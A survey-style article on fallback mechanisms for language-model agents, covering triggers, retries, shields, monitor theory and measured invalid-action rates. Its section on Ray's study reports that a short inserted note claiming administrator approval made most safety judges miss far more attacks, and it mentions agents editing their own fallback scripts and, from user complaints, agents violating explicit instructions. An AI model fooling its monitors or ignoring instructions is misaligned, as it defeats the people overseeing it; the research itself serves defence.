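# Fallback actions for language-model agents that break or fail to follow instructions

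## What a fallback action is and when an agent needs one

A fallback action is what a system does in place of an action that it has rejected or that has failed. The idea is much older than language models. Engineers who build machines from noisy sensors and faulty software have long limited how much the machine relies on any single part. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) reviews these methods and applies them to language models. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, chooses a series of actions, such as looking up an order, editing a file, or moving a character through a game. Sometimes the model chooses an action that does not exist, that its instructions forbid, or that does not work. The designer must decide what happens next and how much of the next choice to leave to the same model.

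### The agent loop

An agent in a small kitchen game, for example, has to cook an onion soup and serve it. The game's state records where the cook stands, what the cook is holding, what is in the pot and how long the pot has been on the heat. The harness, an ordinary program around the model, turns that state into text and puts it in a prompt with the task, the rules and the action set, which is a list of five commands: pick up onion, put onion in pot, pick up plate, serve soup, wait. The model replies with text such as "pick up onion". This reply is only a proposed action and changes nothing in the game until the harness executes it, by matching it to a command and sending that command to the game. The game then changes its state and returns an observation ("you are holding an onion"), which the harness adds to the next prompt, and the cycle starts again.

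Real prompts look much like this. The prompt in *Think Once, Act Fast* (2026) requires an agent in a text game to give one action, copied exactly from a list of legal actions, and its confidence in that action as a number between 0 and 1. The program around the model has several names. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) notes that some authors distinguish a "scaffold", which assembles the prompt and tools beforehand, from a "harness", which runs them, but that the two overlap in practice. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) uses a broad definition, in which the harness determines what the model sees, which tools it may call, how the system recovers from failures and when it stops.

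Fallbacks belong in the harness because it is the part that can block an action. Prompting the model to "use only the listed actions" makes a listed action more likely but doesn't guarantee one. *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, a survey of agent design (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), argues more generally that dependable agents need checks that the harness enforces mechanically, and cannot rely entirely on the model following its prompt.

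### Three kinds of failure

If the model replies "chop onion", that is an invalid action because the command is not on the list and the game has no such move. A reply with no command is also invalid, as is "put onion in pot" when the cook's hands are empty.

Now suppose the instructions also forbid serving soup that has cooked for less than twenty seconds, and the model replies "serve soup" after five. The command is on the list and the game would carry it out, but it is a rule violation because the instructions forbid it.

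An execution failure can happen even when the model makes no mistake. For example, the model replies "pick up plate", which is an allowed and sensible action, and the harness sends the command, but the game server times out.

Whether a bad choice counts as an invalid action or a rule violation often depends on where a programmer wrote the constraint. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents with simulated customers, includes both kinds of constraint in its airline tasks. If the agent charges a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, the booking software returns an error. But the baggage allowance appears only in the policy text, so the software accepts whatever number of paid bags the agent enters. A harness can detect the first mistake from the error, but it detects the second only if somebody has written a check for it. Moving the twenty-second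 rule into the kitchen game's code would likewise turn a violation that returns no error into an invalid action.

A fourth possibility is a poor plan made up of valid actions. The model may reply "wait" forty times in a row while the soup burns, and checks on single actions won't catch the problem because each wait is legal and succeeds.

### What can detect them

A fallback's trigger is the test that decides when the fallback takes over. Six kinds of trigger are common, and they differ mostly in what information they need.

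| Trigger | What it examines | Kitchen example |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | The form of the reply | "First I would look around", with no command in it |
| List of legal actions | Whether the command is in the action set | "chop onion" |
| Precondition check | Whether the current state permits the command | "put onion in pot" with empty hands |
| Rule monitor | The command and the state, against written rules | "serve soup" after five seconds |
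| Error code | The game's answer after execution | A timeout on "pick up plate" |
| Second model | A description of the step, with a request for a verdict | Any of the above, with mistakes of its own |

An error code arrives after the attempt, when harm may already have occurred. The others can run beforehand. Samani and Atkeson add two practical conditions. A filter that changes actions at the moment of execution can block only the violations that its own model of the world predicts, and a monitor that watches an action in progress must hand over early enough for the fallback still to prevent the violation. (Theory also sets limits on which rules any monitor can enforce.)

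The second model is the tempting choice when nobody can write the rule as code, and its errors matter most. Samani and Atkeson discuss a 2023 experiment by Valmeekam and colleagues in which GPT-4 planned how to rearrange stacks of blocks and also judged the plans. It accepted 38 of the 45 invalid plans and rejected one of the 55 valid ones. False alarms, where the trigger fires on a good action, were rare only because the trigger hardly ever fired. When an exact symbolic checker replaced the judge and the same planner revised its rejected plans, 88 of 100 plans ended up valid. A current model would presumably judge better than GPT-4 did, but finding out still requires scoring it against a trustworthy reference. Agreement between two models is a poor substitute because both can miss the same errors.

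Those figures also give a rough idea of when a check is worth having. This one would have stopped seven invalid plans, but it would have taken 100 checks and rejected one good plan. That is worthwhile if an invalid plan breaks a robot's arm, but not if it only wastes two seconds.

A second model can also check whether an agent is ready to leave a fallback. In *Sentry* (2026), a system for recovering from agent failures, a verifier model reads what happened after a repair and judges whether the repair fixed the specific failure that triggered it, not whether the task as a whole is going well.

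### What the system can do instead

The mildest response is a retry, in which the harness reports that "chop onion" is not on the list and prompts the model for another action. The model still makes the whole choice, but with more information. After an execution failure, a retry can repeat an action that already took effect, since the first "pick up plate" may have gone through before the connection dropped. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026), a design proposal without experiments, therefore calls for sorting actions by their side effects and for a fixed budget of attempts, with escalation through three levels of recovery. A fallback can also cause a failure itself. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, list retrying without limit and escalating too late among the typical failures of an agent's loop.

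A somewhat more intrusive approach is to hold the model to alternatives it proposed earlier. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Devil's Advocate*, built an early agent of this kind for websites. Before executing an action, the agent asked the model what the next action should be if its first answer was wrong. It put the alternatives on a stack, with the first choice on top. After each step, the model judged whether the result served the current subtask. If not, the agent went back to the earlier page and took the next alternative from the stack. It wrote a new plan only once the stack was empty.

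On the 812 tasks of WebArena, a set of simulated websites, this agent reached 23.5% with GPT-4, against 22.7% for a tree-search agent and 19.8% for one that planned and acted without stored alternatives. Its lead over tree search is six or seven tasks, too few to mean much. It reduced effort more clearly, with 0.64 plan revisions per task, against 1.16 and 2.03 for the other two. These scores are now out of date. The design also depends on being able to undo actions, which is usually possible on websites but not in kitchen tasks such as serving soup.

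With a backup action, the model no longer makes the current choice. The action may come from a fixed rule ("if the proposal is invalid, wait"), a planner, or a table learned from earlier play, as in CausalPlan, a system for agents in a cooking game. Chowdhury and Li (2026), in *An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration*, give an unusually complete example, in which several copies of GPT-5.4 plan how to restore power after an outage. Before any model call, ordinary code lists the feasible actions. For instance, reconnecting a customer's load is feasible only if the load is still off and live current can reach it. One model call generates several plans from a shortlist of these actions, code simulates each plan, and another call selects one.

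If a call fails, or returns text that the parser cannot read, or names an action or a plan that was not on offer, a formula takes over. For choosing among plans, it computes

S = λ₁·L + λ₂·N − λ₃·V − λ₄·I

where L is the restored load weighted by priority, N the number of critical loads restored, V and I the violations of voltage and line limits, and the λs are weights that the operator sets. The plan with the highest S wins. A physical simulation still checks the action at execution, and if the network would leave its limits, the system cancels the action and restores the previous state.

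In the test on the largest network, with 118 nodes, the models returned no invalid output, so the formula never ran. The good restoration scores on that network therefore cannot support Chowdhury and Li's claim that the mechanism improves reliability. The mechanism may well be worth having in case a model does return invalid output, but this case shows why any claim about a fallback's benefit should come with the rate at which it was triggered.

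In the last two responses, the agent stops trying to choose a better action. In a safe stop, it puts itself into a harmless condition and ends the run; the kitchen agent turns off the stove. In a handover, it asks a person. Samani and Atkeson describe KnowNo, a robot planner that uses a model to score each candidate action and keeps those above a threshold. Its designers calibrated the threshold on examples with known answers, so that the kept set contains the right action with a chosen probability. If one action remains, the robot executes it. Otherwise it asks the user. The probability is guaranteed only under statistical assumptions about how new instructions relate to the calibration examples, and a threshold strict enough to be safe may make the robot ask many questions.

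Agents also recover from errors on their own, which makes the benefit of a fallback harder to measure. *Agent-Diff* (2026), a benchmark of agents on business software, lists a dozen things an agent may do after an error, including repeating the call unchanged, adjusting its parameters, switching tools, waiting, and skipping the blocked item. An agent that receives "no such action" as its next observation and corrects itself one step later gains little from a harness that would have corrected it immediately. A fair test therefore compares a fallback with an agent that receives error messages and continues, rather than one that stops at the first error.

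### How to measure the benefit

Most experiments report a mean score, such as the share of tasks solved or the soups served per game, averaged over runs. Runs differ because models sample their words at random and games draw random starting positions. A random seed is the number that fixes those draws, and the spread across seeds, usually a standard deviation, gives a rough idea of how far to trust a difference between two means. The uncertainty in a mean is easy to understate. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each. Treating the 400 runs as independent gave a standard error of 0.025 on the mean. The correct standard error for performance on tasks of that kind was 0.073, because repeating a task gives no information about tasks outside the sample.

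A user who needs the agent to work every time wants a different number. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, the chance that all of k runs on a task succeed, averaged over tasks. (The similar-looking pass@k is the chance that at least one does.) With c successes in n runs of a task, the unbiased estimate is

pass^k = C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Say the kitchen agent serves its soup in 8 of 10 games. For k = 3 the estimate is C(8,3)/C(10,3) = 56/120, or 0.47. The obvious shortcut, 0.8 cubed, gives 0.51, and Milletarì and Kundu show that it runs too high on average. In the original tests, Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o solved about 61% of retail tasks on a single try and about 25% on all of eight. If every task had carried the same 61% chance, the second figure would have been 2%. Some tasks were evidently near certain for the agent and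 others close to hopeless.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, wanted a measure of consistency that does not simply follow the success rate. Their outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of successful runs on a task. It equals 1 for a task that always succeeds or always fails and 0 for a coin flip. Take two agents that each score 60%. One solves the same six tasks out of ten every time and has a consistency of 1. The other solves every task six times out of ten and gets 0.04. Few runs flatter the erratic agent: with five per task, the number used in the study, even a pure coin flip scores 0.2 on average. Published figures also need some care, since an early preprint of the paper contained an error in this calculation.

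Rabanser and colleagues define fault robustness as accuracy under deliberately injected faults divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% when tools start failing scores 0.75. This ratio can mislead, because a fallback that lowers normal accuracy without changing accuracy under faults will raise it. Across 15 models on two benchmarks, they found low outcome consistency throughout, but fault robustness close to 1 for most models. If this holds more widely, a fallback has less room to help with tool failures than with ordinary run-to-run variation, though the injected faults cover only some of those agents meet in use.

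These measures can move in opposite directions when a designer adds a fallback. The cases below use invented success rates for ten kitchen tasks.

| Change | Mean score | Outcome consistency | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A retry lifts five hopeless tasks to 50%; the other five always succeed | 0.50 → 0.75 | 1.00 → 0.50 | 0.50 → 0.56 |
| A fixed recipe replaces erratic choices; all tasks stood at 60%, now six always succeed and four always fail | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.04 → 1.00 | 0.22 → 0.60 |
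| An oversensitive trigger stops every run; all tasks stood at 50% | 0.50 → 0.00 | 0.00 → 1.00 | 0.13 → 0.00 |

The retry makes the agent better but less predictable, since tasks that used to fail every time now fail about half the time. This lowers outcome consistency and slightly raises pass^3. The recipe doesn't increase the average number of soups solved, but it makes the agent more predictable, so the cook's employer knows which six dishes to put on the menu. The trigger that always stops gives the agent perfect consistency even though it never cooks anything, so consistency isn't enough to judge an agent by. The agent's mean score of zero also depends on how stopping is scored. A benchmark that gives credit only for a finished soup records a failure, whereas Pan and colleagues would count it as reliable behaviour when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete or unsupported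 and abstains or calls a person.

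## What theory says a fallback can achieve

Simple arithmetic predicts how much a fallback should raise an agent's success rate, and when a fallback will lower it instead. A separate body of theory, mostly from control engineering and computer security, gives conditions that guarantee a system never does a particular bad thing, however often its model errs. Such a guarantee doesn't imply a good success rate, since an agent can meet it and still fail every task.

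### A model of the average gain

Suppose a task takes *n* steps and the model chooses a bad action at each step with probability *q*. The trigger catches a fraction *c* of the bad actions, and the fallback then corrects the problem with probability *f*. The trigger also wrongly flags a fraction *a* of the good actions, and the fallback is then good enough with probability *g*.

A step can go well in three ways. The model's action is good and the trigger stays silent, with probability (1 − q)(1 − a). Or the action is good, the trigger fires anyway and the backup is good enough, with probability (1 − q)ag. Or the action is bad, the trigger catches it and the fallback works, with probability qcf. Together these give the success rate per step:

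s = (1 − q)(1 − a(1 − g)) + qcf

If steps are independent and any error that remains ruins the task, the agent completes the task with probability sⁿ. For a task of 50 steps and a model that errs on 2% of them:

| Fallback | Success per step | Task success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 36% |
| Perfect trigger (c = 1, a = 0), f = 0.8 | 0.996 | 82% |
| c = 0.9, a = 0.01, f = g = 0.8 | 0.992 | 68% |
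| c = 0.9, a = 0.10, f = g = 0.8 | 0.975 | 28% |

The agent would do better without the last trigger, even though it catches nine errors in ten. Good actions outnumber bad ones by 49 to 1, so even with a modest false-alarm rate, the trigger replaces many good actions with a backup that fails a fifth of the time.

The block-stacking experiment that Samani and Atkeson discuss gives some support for setting f to 0.8. Of GPT-4's first 100 plans, 40 were valid. Revisions raised the total to 88, repairing 48 of the 60 invalid plans, or 80%. However, these were whole plans, not single steps.

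A fallback breaks even when the errors it repairs equal the good steps it spoils, so that qcf = (1 − q)a(1 − g). The break-even false-alarm rate is

a* = qcf / ((1 − q)(1 − g))

which is 0.0144/0.196, or about 7.3%, in the example. The length of the task drops out. At break-even the trigger fires on f/(1 − g) good actions for every bad one it catches, here four.

The formula also implies that better models need more precise triggers. If q falls from 2% to 0.2%, the break-even false-alarm rate falls from 7.3% to 0.7%, so a trigger that helped an old model can make its successor do worse. The GPT-4 judge from the same experiment stopped seven bad plans for each good plan it rejected, but that ratio was so good only because nearly half the plans were invalid. If a judge with the same error rates checked individual steps of the 50-step task, it would catch 16% of the bad actions, but its false-alarm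 rate of 1.8% would exceed the break-even rate of 1.3%, so task success would fall from 36% to 34%.

A better backup also raises the break-even rate, to 29% with g = 0.95. With g = 1, false alarms do no harm. This supports pairing a crude trigger with a mild fallback such as a retry, because a model that was right can propose the same action again.

### When the assumptions fail

Many uncaught errors aren't fatal, because agents notice and correct them. Suppose the agent later repairs half of all failed steps, whether the model or the backup caused them. The success rate without a fallback rises from 36% to 61%, and the rate with the better of the two imperfect triggers rises from 68% to 83%. The fallback's benefit shrinks from 32 percentage points to 22. The break-even rate stays at 7.3%, because self-correction halves both the gain and the loss.

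Errors also cluster in hard tasks. If half the tasks are free of errors and the other half have an error rate of 4% per step, the average is still 2%, but the agent now completes 56% of tasks without a fallback. With the same trigger (a = 0.01), success on the hard tasks rises from 13% to 52%, but success on the easy ones falls from 100% to 90%, because there the trigger can only raise false alarms. A business that uses the agent only for easy tasks would therefore be worse off with the trigger. Across all tasks, the average gain is 15 points, less than half of what the simple model predicts.

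Failures within one step are not independent either. A retry puts the same model in nearly the same situation, and in measurements of repeated attempts, a model that had just failed was more likely than average to fail again. A second model used as the trigger may be prone to the same mistakes as the planner. Samani and Atkeson cite a study of molecule design in which every language model tested underestimated the same quantity, so reweighting the models' predictions could not remove the error. For mistakes of this kind, c is close to zero, even if the checker does well on others.

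Estimating these quantities requires more than a record of final outcomes, which reflect both the model's reliability and that of the repair. Samani and Atkeson therefore recommend logging each of the model's proposals before any other component changes it. They also recommend checking a random sample of what the system would otherwise let through. Without that sample, missed errors go uncounted and c is overestimated.

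### Comparing the backup with what would have happened

Labelling every action good or bad is crude, because some mistakes cost two seconds and others lose the customer. A more general form gives each action a value. Let Q(s, x) be the expected final score if the agent takes action x in state s and then continues without the fallback. The expected gain from the fallback is

E[ Σ ( Q(s, backup action) − Q(s, model's action) ) ]

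where the sum runs over the steps at which the trigger fires, and the average is over runs with the fallback in place. Each term is the effect of one substitution, and together they account for the whole difference between the agent with the fallback and the agent without it.

A harness for a kitchen game might always use "wait" as its backup action. If the model outputs "put onion in pot" when its hands are empty, the game would have ignored the command anyway, so waiting gains nothing even though the trigger was right. If the model outputs "serve soup" after five seconds, waiting gains nearly the value of a whole soup. A trigger's benefit therefore can't be judged from how often it fires or how often it is correct.

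### A simple controller behind a complex one

All of this concerns averages, but an engineer building an aircraft wants some failures never to happen, even if the main software is too complex to verify. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (Lui Sha, 2001) addresses this problem with the Simplex architecture. It splits the control system into a high-performance controller for ordinary use and a high-assurance controller that gives up performance for stability and is simple enough to verify formally.

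Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the principle with a sorting program. A fast program sorts a list, but nobody has managed to verify it. It can access the list only through a verified interface that lets it rearrange items but not add, change or delete any. When it finishes, verified code checks whether the items are in order. If the program is late or wrong, Bubble Sort, which is slow but verified, sorts the list instead. The output is correct whatever replaces the fast program, even a person sorting by hand. In terms of the model above, c and f both equal 1, so the error rate q affects only the speed.

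Sorted lists are unusually easy to check, but nobody can say in general whether a steering command is the right one. Sha's design therefore checks whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state that the simple controller can stabilise. The system rejects any command that might not, and accepts the rest. Sha gives the Boeing 777 as an example in service. Its secondary controller is based on control laws from the 747 that had been in use for over 25 years, and the newer, more complex controller should keep the aircraft within the range that the old one can handle.

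The guarantee holds only if faults in the complex part cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs in time, and the simple part works under all the faults the designers assumed. An agent harness can easily break the first condition, for instance by storing the fallback script in a folder the agent can edit.

### Switching while recovery is still possible

Sha showed how to design the recovery systematically for machines that engineers can approximate, piece by piece, with linear equations. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute a safe region for agents that learn by trial and error. Their algorithm needs a safety rule, written in a formal logic of time, and a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action. It solves a game in which the environment always makes the worst move the model permits, and finds every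 state from which the agent can avoid ever breaking the rule. The resulting program, called a shield, allows every action that is certain to keep the agent in these states and blocks all others.

In their example, an agent controls the inlet valve of a 100-litre water tank. Up to two litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and there may be no outflow. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres. Nothing would go wrong for the first three seconds after opening it, but by then six more litres could have flowed in, and no permitted action could have stopped them.

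A shield can act before the agent, by giving it a list of safe actions, or after it, by replacing unsafe choices. In the second arrangement, the agent may rank several actions. The shield executes the highest-ranked safe action and chooses one itself only if every ranked action is unsafe. The action it chooses can be any safe one and need not help with the task. The proof therefore establishes safety but puts no bound on f and g, the chances that the backup serves the task.

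Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then force a violation. This holds only relative to the model, so if the model is so coarse that it includes events that never happen, the shield will still block some actions that are safe in the real world.

Computing a shield in advance can take too long when a system has many variables. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Dynamics via Model Predictive Shielding* (Bastani, 2019) introduced model-predictive shielding for robots. This method checks only the current situation, while the robot runs, and relies on the idea of a recoverable state. A state is recoverable if the backup policy, starting there, avoids unsafe states and within N steps reaches a state where it can remain safe indefinitely.

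Before each action, the program simulates the learned policy's chosen action, then simulates the backup policy from the resulting state for up to N steps. If the backup succeeds, the robot takes the learned action. Otherwise, it takes the backup's action from its current state. The proof is by induction. The robot starts in a safe resting state, and every later step either enters a state that the program has just found to be recoverable or follows the backup along a path already known to be safe. The robot needn't come to a full stop, because the learned policy resumes as soon as one of its actions passes the check.

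Suppose soup burns after 60 seconds, and walking back to turn off the stove takes eight. The harness can allow the cook a ten-second errand that begins by second 42, because the cook will be free by second 52 with just enough time to return. A trigger that fires at second 59 detects the danger too late for the cook to prevent it. A faster backup would let the errand start later, so improving the backup also gives the main policy more freedom. Conversely, Bastani notes that a robot whose backup works only when the robot is at rest may never move.

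Bastani's theorem requires known, deterministic dynamics. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) relaxes this requirement by learning the dynamics from data and accepting states that are recoverable with high probability. The permitted risks add up over a run, so a tolerance of 0.1% per step limits the total risk to 5% over 50 steps.

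These methods assume that the system starts out safe. If it doesn't, a strict check can block recovery. *SiLR* (Zhou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a language-model agent in a simulated power grid that began with overloaded lines. A gate tried each proposed action on a copy of the simulator, and after a rejection the model proposed again, up to three times per step. When the gate accepted only actions that left the grid fully repaired, none of the 21 runs recovered, because no single action could repair the grid. When it accepted any action that overloaded no new line and made no overloaded line appreciably worse, all 21 recovered.

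Gates that accepted any fall in the total overload, or a small rise, recovered at most 9 of the 21 runs, but those 21 runs came from three selected scenarios. Across all 24 scenarios, the best total-overload setting recovered 96 of 120 runs, while the line-by-line gate recovered all 120 and the strict gate again recovered none. The evidence that the strict gate fails is therefore stronger than the evidence against the total-overload gates.

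### What stopping and editing can enforce

Researchers in computer security have studied which rules a monitor can enforce when it sees only the actions so far. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, proved that a monitor that can do nothing but stop a program can enforce only safety properties. A safety property forbids a violation that can be seen at a definite moment and that no later action can undo. "Send no messages after reading a file" is a safety property, but "every customer who pays receives the service" isn't, because at any moment the service might still come. A monitor can prevent a seller who has been paid from doing anything except providing the service, but it can't make the seller provide it.

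Stopping a program can't enforce even some safety properties. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a given number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but time keeps passing after the program stops. The monitor must also see every relevant action. Schneider points out that a program may have many ways to send a message, some of them deep in the system, and that a rule about sending messages holds only if whoever writes it has identified them all.

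Bauer, Ligatti and Walker (2002), in *More Enforceable Security Policies*, gave monitors further powers.

| Power | Example | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | End the run when the agent is about to serve raw soup | The rule requires something to happen |
| Suppress | Drop "serve soup" and let the run continue | The agent needs the result of the dropped action |
| Insert | Turn off the stove when the agent is about to quit | The monitor can't perform the action itself |
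| Edit (suppress and insert) | Hold back "take apples" until "pay" arrives, then release both | The agent needs the apples before it pays |

Bauer and colleagues prove that if a program can halt at any moment without notice, and the monitor must never alter a run that obeys the rule, then even a monitor that can edit the program's actions can enforce only safety properties. Suppose the rule is that shoppers must pay for what they take, and a shopper has taken apples but not yet paid. If the monitor does nothing, the run may end there and break the rule. If it intervenes, it may alter a run in which the shopper was about to pay.

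The result changes when the monitor can detect, from an exit signal or a timeout, that the program is about to stop. It can then insert missing actions, such as releasing a resource that the program still holds. An agent harness is well placed to do this because it runs the loop and can detect the last step. It can therefore take a required final action, such as turning off a stove, at the end of every run, whatever the model proposed.

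### From monitors to tool-using agents

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends this theory to language-model agents whose tool calls can't be undone. Its running example is an assistant that has access to email and payments and must follow three rules: keep transfers to any recipient under a daily cap, send nothing after the user withdraws permission, and email personal data only to recipients on an approved list.

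Ray considers a gate that decides before each action and has exact answers to the questions in its rules, and proves that it can enforce all the safety properties its memory can track, and only those. These include the cap and the withdrawal of permission, but not "Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation." A monitor with editing powers could hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but a gate must either allow or block it. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it disturbs a run that would have obeyed the rule. Letting the gate substitute another action can help the agent with its task but doesn't make more rules enforceable.

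Another theorem shows that if rules may use two counters that go down as well as up, no program can always determine whether a given set of rules will ever block anything. Ordinary caps and permissions avoid this problem.

The rule about personal data is harder, because somebody or something has to judge what counts as personal. A fallible judge misses some violations and blocks some harmless actions, and Ray shows that no rule using the same information can beat a fixed trade-off between the two. Misses also accumulate. If a share q of steps are violations, the judge misses a share β of them and steps are independent, the chance of at least one missed violation in H steps is

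1 − (1 − qβ)ᴴ

With q = 0.02, β = 0.1 and H = 50, this comes to 9.5%. Lowering it to 1% would require a judge that misses only one violation in a hundred.

Ray tested 23 models as judges on 132 short instructions, 35 of which were attack goals, and set each judge's threshold with a statistical method that bounds the miss rate. With a 5% bound, every judge blocked every instruction. The small sample is enough to explain this, because half of the 35 attack goals is too few for the method to certify a 5% bound for any judge. With a 10% bound, one judge, Gemma-2-9B, missed 1% of the attacks but blocked 78% of the harmless instructions. These bounds are guaranteed only if nobody is trying to fool the judge. At a fixed threshold, inserting a 16-token note about an administrator's approval raised the miss rate of 8 of 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points.

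Blocking also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and have equally accurate judges. After a block, one of them ends safely and the other proposes a fresh violation. No amount of data from ungated runs can tell them apart, so logs of an agent without a fallback can't settle how well the fallback would work. With a full model of the agent's reactions, the best gate blocks an action when

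λp − w(1 − p) ≥ Γ

Here p is the probability that the action is a violation, λ the weight on violations, w the loss from blocking a harmless action, and Γ the extra future loss that blocking causes. This is the earlier comparison of values, with the agent's reaction included.

Ray ran an agent for 949 episodes without a gate and for the same number with each of two gates. A gate with a 3-billion-parameter judge cut successful attacks from 45 to 4 by blocking 78% of calls, but task success fell from 25% to 18%. A gate with a 7-billion-parameter judge blocked 12% of calls and left task success almost unchanged at 24%, but the drop in successful attacks, from 45 to 30, wasn't statistically significant. In a separate comparison on 389 matched tasks, the stricter gate prevented 34 attacks that had succeeded without it, while 5 attacks succeeded only with it. The lighter gate prevented 29, while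 22 succeeded only with it. Ray attributes the attacks that succeeded only with a gate to the agent changing its behaviour after a block.

### Where open-ended tools break the guarantees

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, argue that shielding requires knowing how the environment affects safety, and that this assumption inherently fails in the environments of language-model agents. They propose separate checks on the plan, the current situation and the execution, each with its own probability of holding. If each holds 95% of the time given that the previous ones did, all three hold about 86% of the time. Their position paper reports no experiments. Their objection to shielding is sound for a web browser or a command line, but the general claim is too broad, since a payment service with a fixed interface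 is as easy to model as a water tank.

With tools like these, a single command can run any program, so there is no short list of actions to check, and the gate may miss some routes to a forbidden result. A harness can't predict how a remote website will respond, so it can't simulate a proposed action the way Bastani or Zhou and colleagues do. Alshiekh and colleagues' proof doesn't help here either, because it guarantees that the shield prevents violations only while the environment matches its model.

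An agent may also have no safe state to stop in. A robot can stand still, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's booking may leave the customer with no booking. Ray's theorem assumes that a blocked action has no external effect, and it explicitly excludes delays and the agent's later retries.

A gate can still enforce a narrower limit, such as a daily cap on transfers, even on an agent with a command line, provided that the payment credentials are kept behind the gate and every transfer has to pass through it. The cap limits how much money leaves the account, but the agent may still send the full amount allowed to the wrong person.

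## What agent logs and engineering reports show

A fallback's value depends on how often a model proposes an action that the harness can't use or shouldn't carry out. Published rates of invalid actions range from zero to about a third, partly because models have to express actions in different formats.

### How often models propose unusable actions

In *REASONING COMPILER*, Tang, Priebe and colleagues (2025) counted how often a fallback ran in their system for speeding up the programs that run neural networks. A language model reads a program and proposes changes from a fixed list, such as splitting a loop into smaller blocks, and a tree search decides which changed versions to develop further. At each step the harness discards proposals that aren't on the list or don't fit the program. The fallback runs only if no proposals are left, and picks a legal change at random.

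The table shows the share of steps that triggered the fallback, and how much faster one test program (a layer of Llama-3-8B) became after the search had tried 36 versions and after it had tried 600.

| Model that proposes changes | Fallback rate | Speedup after 36 versions | Speedup after 600 versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 7.1× | 11.3× |
| o1-mini | 0% | 4.6× | 11.8× |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.08% | 9.7× | 9.8× |
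| DeepSeek distilled, 32B | 0.17% | 8.1× | 10.0× |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 10.5% | 5.9× | 10.5× |
| DeepSeek distilled, 7B | 17.2% | 4.9× | 11.6× |
| None (tree search alone) | – | 4.7× | 9.9× |

These rates probably understate how many proposals were invalid, because a step with five bad proposals and one good one doesn't count as a fallback.

The model that needed the fallback most often still ended with one of the best speedups. Tree search without a model, in the last row, in effect always uses the fallback and still reached 9.9×, which helps explain why. A random change does little damage here because a cost model scores each new version and the search drops the poor ones. An agent that changes a customer's booking has no such protection. Tang and colleagues didn't run the system without the fallback, so the fallback's contribution is unknown, though probably small.

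All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025. The best figure for a 2026 model comes from Chowdhury and Li, whose power-grid agents ran on GPT-5.4 and returned no invalid output on the largest network. The test had 25 outages, step limits of 10 and 15, and four model calls per step, for at most 2,500 calls. Zero failures in 2,500 independent calls are still compatible with a true failure rate of about 0.12%. At that rate, a service that makes a million calls a day would need its fallback more than a thousand times daily.

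### How the action format changes the rate

*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) tested agents on 104 tasks on live websites, using small, cheap models, mainly GPT-5-nano. It compared two formats for the same basic actions, such as clicking and typing. When the model had to write out each action and name its target, 34% of its actions were invalid, often because it named a button or link that wasn't on the page. When the harness listed the valid actions and the model returned an identifier from the list, the rate fell to 2%.

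Giving the model a list of valid actions uses fewer resources than most fallbacks, but it hides some errors instead of removing them. Without the list, a model that couldn't determine the right action would name a button that didn't exist, which the harness could detect. With the list, it tends to output an arbitrary entry, which the harness executes. The rate of invalid actions therefore falls more than the rate of bad actions.

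In a third format, the agent could also search Google or go straight to any web address, and 3% of its actions were invalid. When the model got stuck, it often used these two commands as its own fallback, which sometimes got it unstuck. However, 32% of its jumps to an address led to pages that didn't exist, and about 17% of all its actions led outside the website the task required.

Even with plans based on human experts' annotations, the agent completed only 36.4% of tasks in this format. A perfect fallback for invalid actions would still have left most of the failed tasks unsolved. About 3% of actions were invalid and each task took about seven actions, which gives roughly 0.2 invalid actions per task, so at most one task in five contained any. Another 34% of actions were valid but changed nothing on the page. A harness could detect these by comparing the page before and after each action,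 though it would wrongly flag some actions that have no visible effect.

Aghzal and colleagues recommend adding an action that lets the model signal uncertainty or request a new plan, so that it doesn't have to choose a click at every step. This would give the harness a new trigger for fallbacks, but only when the model detects that it is lost.

### Complaints from users and records from production

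An invalid action usually leaves an error in the log, but a broken instruction may show up only in a user's complaint. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) therefore studied complaints in *Babysitting AI Agents*. They collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, dated January 2025 to June 2026, and used a language model to find accounts of agents that handled a delegated task in a way the user didn't expect. This yielded 6,623 reported failures in 4,367 posts. In 13.0% of them, the agent violated an explicit instruction, and in 11.5% it departed from the expected course, such as a plan the user had approved. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that the agent kept running without making progress. Checks on single actions can't catch that problem, because each action can be valid by itself.

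These percentages are shares of complaints. They don't mean that agents violate instructions in 13% of runs, because people rarely post about runs that went well. Mittal and colleagues also excluded outages and cases where the agent couldn't do the task, so the sample contains few execution failures such as those caused by broken tools.

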